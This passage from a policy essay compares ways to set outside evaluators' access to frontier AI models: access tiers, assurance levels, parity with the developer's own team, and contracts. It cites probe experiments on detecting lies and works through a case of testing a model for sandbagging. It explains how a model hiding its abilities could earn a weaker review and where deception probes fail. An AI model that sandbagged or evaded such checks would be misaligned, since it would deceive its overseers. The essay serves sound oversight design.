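A shared label would save a lot of explanation, but readers have to check what access it covers. AL2 is described generally as "grey-box", and the same paper's grey-box category includes some activations, but the list for AL2 leaves them out. An evaluator who agreed to AL2 expecting to run a probe could find that they don't have the activations they need.

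Tying the standard to current practice can also keep it low. The Code defines best practice as what providers accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. If most of them give outsiders little access, an interpretation based on common practice will require little. Charnock and colleagues expect to revise their levels as practice changes, and warn that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" isn't necessarily enough to comply with the Code.

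### Access matched to the claim

A third approach bases access on what the evaluator is supposed to establish. Brundage and colleagues, in the auditing paper led by AVERI, want access to be proportional to an audit's scope and the confidence that readers need. They describe four AI Assurance Levels and acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | Example of a conclusion |
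|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box use of several versions, with chains of thought and logits; limited company documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, staff interviews, removal of any safeguard | The developer's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules |
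| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, short-notice inspections | The developer is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

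The access levels AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator was allowed to do, while the assurance levels describe how far a reader can trust the evaluator's conclusion. Evaluators get logits at AAL-1 in the assurance scheme, but not until AL3 in the access scheme.

The assurance levels differ largely in how far the auditor trusts the company to be honest. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the tested model is the one in use, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is determined to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues think treaties between countries might one day require it. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January they guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in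 early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

They also argue that if a developer withholds access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client won't produce its records. The auditor would then report that it could not support the claim, or would count the refusal against the developer. This gives the developer a reason to grant access even where no law requires it.

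The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, rests on a similar idea. It sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". AEF-1 recommends sharing the system prompt, training information, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and allowing evaluators to fine-tune the model if customers can. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. AEF-1 doesn't list the access that each kind of test requires, so its main value may be that evaluators can cite it when they turn down work they can't do properly.

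### Leaving it to the contract

Where no law or code applies, the developer decides who gets access, and a contract records the terms. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a custom agreement whose terms the public rarely sees. Under its published conditions, OpenAI offers deeper access when an evaluation requires it. Anthropic is developing tiers that give some evaluators more access than others.

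Developers have good reasons to want this discretion. They bear most of the commercial loss if something leaks, and they know which systems can support an outsider safely. A contract can also change faster than a law. A 2023 regulation listing the necessary kinds of access might well have omitted activation verbalisers, which hardly anyone had thought of then, and could have required something that later proved useless.

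A contract lets the developer influence the timing, scope and publication of a review of its own product. It can also let the developer look for an evaluator who asks for less. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms to prevent this.

### What extra access buys

All these rules assume that somebody knows how much access a test needs. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in a paper published on 25 November 2026. They varied three resources: how far into the model an auditor can see (ℓ), how many queries the auditor can make (n), and the size of the probe that the auditor trains (p). For each combination they trained many probes and recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). Combinations with the same score form a level curve:

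P(ℓ, n, p) = c

If a curve includes one point with deep access and few queries and another with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade depth of access against the number of queries. An auditor has no reason to request extra access if it never raises the score.

The answer depended heavily on the task. To estimate whether a small classifier treats two groups differently, auditors mostly needed more queries and bigger probes. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the auditors were estimating a difference between average outputs.

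In this task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance at detecting this (an AUROC of about 0.50), however many queries they made. Access to the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

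The third task is the closest to a test for sandbagging. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The average scores were approximately as follows, with the upper-left figure worked out from the reported gain:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

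Access to one hidden layer made 100 transcripts slightly more useful than 3,000 without it. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Developers worried about leaks could therefore withhold most of the model's layers from the evaluator.

The results were much worse on unfamiliar lies. The researchers had trained the probes on cases where a prompt told the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on that kind of lie to 0.67 on others. On one kind, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More data often made these results worse, and so did more access in some cases, probably because the probes had learned details of the training examples.

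An auditor would rarely have genuine examples of deceptive sandbagging on a dangerous-capability test, so the 0.67 is probably a better guide than the 0.98. The access needed also varied by model. With only the reply text, the score was 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model on which deeper layers kept helping. A regulator who based the access requirement on tests of Gemma would have set it too low for Mistral.

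Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes substitute for one another. Charnock and colleagues had written that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Charnock and colleagues had in mind flaws such as hidden backdoors. Finding these resembles the dishonest-developer task, where no number of queries could make up for missing access. In the fairness task, an auditor who couldn't see inside the model could compensate by running more queries.

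### One request under each rule

Suppose a new model solves 30% of 200 hacking tasks, about the same as its predecessor. The developer would need stronger safeguards if the model could really solve more than 50%. It asks an outside evaluator to confirm that the model isn't sandbagging. (These numbers are invented.)

The request combines two claims. One is that the model couldn't pass 50% even if somebody drew out everything it can do. The other is that it didn't hold back deliberately. Fine-tuning, the most successful method in AISI's sandbagging contest, can test the claim about ability. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a 30% score is

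√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

so a score of 34% after fine-tuning could easily be chance, but a score of 55% would mean that the developer should not rely on the original result. It still wouldn't prove intent, since fine-tuning can also teach new abilities. To investigate intent, the evaluator would want raw reasoning, activations and probably some training data. Even then, nobody could prove that the model never sandbags, only that good attempts to catch it had failed.

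Under parity, the evaluator gets the equivalent of whatever the developer's team used. If the team fine-tuned the model, ran deception probes and suppressed its evaluation awareness, the evaluator can do all three. This should be fairly cheap because the tools already exist. Four weeks of computing might cost about $32,000, as in the earlier example, plus supervision and security. But if the team only ran the hacking tasks and read some transcripts, parity alone gives the evaluator nothing more, so developers that check less have to provide less access. Apollo Research's fixed minimum matters more than parity for this request because it includes fine-tuning and activations regardless of what the developer's team did.

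An evaluator's access level can depend on the same result the evaluator is supposed to check. The new model's low score is about the same as the old one's, so it looks like a minor update and gets AL1. The evaluator can then read its reasoning, sample checkpoints and use a version without refusals, but can't fine-tune it. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models has a similar weakness, because a model that hides its ability on the benchmarks would satisfy that part of the test.

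A developer could avoid much of this by basing the access level on facts the model can't influence, such as the computing power used to train it. If the new model took ten times as much as its predecessor and showed no improvement, that would be a reason to give the evaluator more access. AL2 would then allow fine-tuning, and AL3 would add activations for the question of intent. AL3 would cost considerably more if the developer had to build an interface and a secure environment first, and the evaluation would take longer than 20 business days.

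If the claim being tested determines access, the evaluator gets fine-tuning access to test the model's ability and some internal access to test its intent. Brundage and colleagues place the investigation of sandbagging at AAL-2, partly because it uses model internals. A full audit at that level would cost $1 million or more and take months, by which time the developer might have released a successor. But that price includes a review of the company's wider practices, so an evaluator who tested only the claim about ability could probably finish within the Code's 20 business days for much less.

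This rule gives the developer a reason to ask for a weaker claim. The claim "We found no sign of sandbagging in the transcripts" requires very little access, and many readers wouldn't notice how weak it is. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge, which would help. The evaluation report should also state which claim the evaluator tested and which tools it asked for but didn't get.

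Developers could choose to grant any of this access by contract. One company might give the evaluator an office and every tool its own staff use, while another might offer only a week of access to the model's raw reasoning. Voluntary contracts cost the developer least, since it can refuse whatever is expensive. But a refusal may never become public, and the evaluator can't show what the missing test would have found. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 could decline the job or limit its conclusion, though the developer might then hire someone less careful.

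### Combining the rules

Matching access to the claim seems the best main rule. It gives a reason for each permission an evaluator needs and can show when a permission is unnecessary. The November experiments support it, since the value of internal access ranged from almost nothing to decisive depending on the task. They also suggest requesting limited access at first. For the question of intent, the evaluator could start with a server-side probe on a few layers and request more access if the results were unclear.

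Parity is a useful check on the developer's answer. A company that says a test doesn't need activations should have to explain why its own team used them. But parity isn't enough by itself, because it makes outsiders' access depend on how thorough the insiders were. Access levels work best as a starting offer and a shared vocabulary, provided a model's own test scores don't decide its level. The contract would still cover how the developer provides access, including where the work happens, what information may leave and who needs a background check.

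Somebody also has to resolve disagreements over access. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation with quick deadlines, so that a developer can't stall until a model is released. In Europe, the AI Office could prevent some disputes by publishing guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access, as Apollo Research proposes. The office could start with sandbagging, since the Code already requires evaluators to guard against it, and say whether access to fine-tuning and activations is "appropriate" when testing for it.
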